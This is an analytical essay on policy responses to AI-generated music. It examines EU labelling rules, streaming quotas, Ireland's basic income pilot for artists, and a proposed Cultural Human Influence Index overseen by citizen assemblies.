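Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some labelling of AI-generated content since August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, although later amendments gave generators already on the market a few more months to comply. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes, but for obviously artistic works they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

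Under the Act, a deepfake must resemble a real person, place or event. An AI song in an invented voice probably doesn't qualify, so its listeners may never see a label. The hidden marks could be more useful to streaming services, which would no longer have to guess from traces in the sound whether a song is AI-generated. But an uploader who can fool a detector by speeding up a recording may also be able to damage a mark, and people can use generators that don't add one.

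### Quotas

Quotas protect creators' audiences more directly. France has long required radio stations to play a minimum share of French-language songs, generally 40%, and Canada requires at least 35% of the popular music on commercial stations to be Canadian. EU law requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works. A government could set a similar minimum for human-made music.

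A quota for human works in streaming catalogues would do nothing at present, because only 6.3% of TIDAL's tracks were AI-generated even before the service began deleting them. A quota for recommendations would have more effect. If software chose 70% of what people played and 90% of its choices had to be human works, AI works could get at most 7% of plays through recommendations, plus any plays from listeners who looked for them. A service could still fill the human quota with famous old songs. French radio rules partly avoid this by reserving some airtime for new artists or recent releases.

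A quota for human-made music would need a legal definition of the term, which would raise the same problems that services already have with AI-assisted songs. It would also limit some people's expression. Someone who can't sing or play because of a disability may have a lot to say in a song that AI performs, and the quota would make that song harder to find. A language quota has the opposite weakness, since a station could use AI songs in French to help meet it.

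### Paying artists to keep working

Ireland has tested whether a guaranteed income helps artists keep working. For three years from 2022, the government paid 2,000 artists €325 a week. It chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and followed about 1,000 unsuccessful applicants as a control group. Because the choice was random, differences between the groups are good evidence of the payments' effects.

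The consultancy Alma Economics estimated in a 2025 cost-benefit analysis for the government that recipients earned over €500 a month more from their art and about €280 a month less from other work. It put the benefit to society at €1.39 for every €1 of public money. Most of that benefit was the monetary value assigned to recipients' improved wellbeing, so the figure does not mean the scheme paid for itself. The government decided to follow the pilot with a permanent scheme.

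The results give some support to the idea that pay affects whether artists leave the field. An artist with €325 a week can afford to turn down other work and practise, and beginners may lose that ability if AI takes the small jobs that used to support them. But the trial compared artists with and without the money and did not test whether the payment could offset competition from AI. It also can't show what would happen if every artist received the payment, since the 2,000 recipients may have earned some of their extra income at the expense of artists outside the scheme.

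Cost is the obvious objection. Payments to 2,000 artists come to about €34 million a year, and covering 8,000 would cost €135 million. A larger scheme would also attract people who had not called themselves artists before, and officials would have to decide who counted as one. The payments also do nothing to bring in listeners, so a country could support thousands of songwriters while its people listened mostly to AI-generated music.

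### Can anyone measure human influence?

Sahoo proposes to address influence itself. A government would calculate a Cultural Human Influence Index,

w_p π_p + w_s π_s + w_r π_r + w_d π_d,

from the production, selection, participation and diversity indices, with weights (w) that add up to 1. Companies whose AI systems reach enough people would report their contributions every quarter. If any of the four fell by more than a set amount within a year, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would have to justify themselves.

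The production index is the easiest to measure, at least for music, but it depends on whether AI-assisted songs count as human. If 1% of listening went to fully AI-generated songs and 40% to AI-assisted ones, the index would be 0.99 with the assisted songs counted as human and 0.59 otherwise. The index would also have to exclude fake plays, which may make up most of AI music's share on Deezer.

The selection index would require every service to record how often its staff overrule its software. A company could raise its score by having an employee reject a few recommendations at random. An editor who carefully checked the software's recommendations, but rarely overruled them because they were good, might not count as overseeing it.

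Sahoo defines the participation index as the time people spend interacting with other people, divided by the total time they spend interacting with people or AI. Someone who talks to friends for two hours a day and then adds half an hour with an AI tutor lowers her score from 1 to 0.8, even though she spends as much time with people as before. Measuring the index would also require surveys and records from people's devices, which many people would reasonably refuse to share.

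A subtler problem is that the diversity index doesn't measure whether AI and human works belong to the same categories. It divides the entropy of AI works, a measure of how evenly they are spread across categories, by the entropy of human works, and caps the result at 1. Suppose human music in a country is divided equally among four local styles, while 70% of AI music is in one of those styles and 10% in each of the others. The index is 0.68. If the AI music were instead divided equally among four foreign styles, the index would be 1. An index below 1 would also rise if human music became less varied. Sahoo partly recognises this second problem by requiring citizen assemblies to reset the index's minimum acceptable score if AI makes human culture less diverse.

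A government could produce a rough production index now, at least for music, and might get useful trends from it. The other three indices depend on data that nobody has or on definitions that are easy to exploit. Adding the indices together would make matters worse, because a rise in one could hide a fall in another. Sahoo's plan to investigate a fall in any single index is much better than relying on the total.

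### Letting citizens decide

Permanent citizen assemblies would set the weights and thresholds. Sahoo proposes choosing their members by lottery, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous communities and linguistic minorities, and giving the assemblies binding power over regulators instead of the usual advisory role. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release. Companies would also have to show that human creators could still make a living in the fields the companies entered, mainly by sharing licence revenue.

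An assembly is the only measure here that gives people who are neither artists nor shareholders a direct say. It also fits the standard for permanent disempowerment discussed at the start, under which people keep their influence as long as they can change the rules. Sahoo admits that organised groups could capture an assembly, that official lists of a community's values could freeze a culture that is still changing, and that poorer countries may lack the means to run one. Members might also freely vote for more AI. Sahoo would respect that choice and keep the means to reverse it. This seems right, although it leaves no guarantee that human influence would survive.

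Approval before release is the most troubling part. A body that decides which kinds of storytelling software the public may use would have considerable power over expression, and courts in some countries would probably strike down the requirement. Approval could also be slow, because the assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles. Sahoo offers a proof that a new kind of application causes no disempowerment while it awaits approval, but the same is true of any application that people aren't allowed to use, so the proof doesn't help an assembly decide what to approve.

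### Rules that stop at the border

AI companies can train their models in whichever country has the most permissive law, so governments that want their investment have a reason to weaken copyright. Australia is the latest country to face this dispute. Open Research, Copyright and Archives' *November Copyright Reads (2026)* (2026) lists reports that Kate Bush, Grace Jones and CISAC, the confederation of royalty societies, have urged the Australian government to protect artists' rights in its decisions on AI.

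A strict law on AI training would preserve Australian artists' claim to payment from companies that train models in Australia. It would do much less to protect their audience, since music from models trained elsewhere can still fill Australian playlists. Labelling rules and quotas are harder to avoid because they apply where people listen. But they apply only within the country that sets them, and a musician from a small country may have most of her listeners abroad. An Irish basic income would support an Irish musician even if most of her listeners were in Germany, where an Irish quota would not apply.
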